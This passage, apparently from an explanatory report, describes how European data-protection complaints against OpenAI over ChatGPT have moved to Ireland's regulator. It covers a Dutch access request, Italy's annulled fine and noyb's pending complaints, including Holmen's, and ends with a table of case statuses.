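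OpenAI said its training data have no index of people. It could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but that would not find every passage about the person. It searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. When the complainant objected to training on their data, OpenAI promised to filter their verified details out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

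The Irish regulator asked the complainant whether they were still dissatisfied, received no reply, and treated the case as resolved in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. It made no finding on whether OpenAI's answer complied with the GDPR. The training data could still have contained information about this person despite the failed search, because most pages that mention someone do not include their email address.

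### Enforcement in Europe

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, the largest European penalty over ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, which leaves open whether OpenAI broke the GDPR.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore became OpenAI's lead regulator through the company's Irish business, in February 2024 according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. ChatGPT had launched in November 2022, but a task force of European regulators had noted that pending cases should move to the lead regulator if the alleged breach was continuing.

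According to the Forum, only Italy's regulator has published a final enforcement decision on GDPR violations from ChatGPT's launch period, which the Forum counts as ending in March 2023. The Forum suggests that the move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen other investigations.

noyb tried to keep Holmen's case out of Ireland. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the people who control the model work in the United States and that the Dublin office mostly handles sales. A search on LinkedIn had found only 22 employees there. The complaint also accused OpenAI of using the office to shelter behind the Irish regulator's "protection by inaction". The argument failed to keep the case in Norway. By 30 June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead, according to the case log kept by noyb.

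| Case | First step | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch access request | Complaint in October 2023 | Settled in Ireland in May 2025, with no finding on the law |
| noyb's first complaint, on inaccurate data and access | Filed in Austria in April 2024 | Moved to Ireland; still pending 19 months after filing |
| Italy's fine | Imposed in December 2024 | Annulled in Rome in March 2026 |
| Holmen's complaint | Filed in Norway in March 2025 | Moved to Ireland; still pending 20 months after filing |

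The first noyb complaint followed a similar route. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator first tried to arrange a settlement. OpenAI then replied to the complainant's access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September 2024 the Austrian regulator decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the case had reached a complaints unit in Dublin.

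Because of the delays, no final European decision in these cases has settled whether a false statement such as the one about Holmen breaches the accuracy principle, or whether blocking a name satisfies the right to erasure. Until one does, someone in Holmen's position has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own procedure. The delays don't prove that the complaints are weak or that the Irish regulator will reject them.
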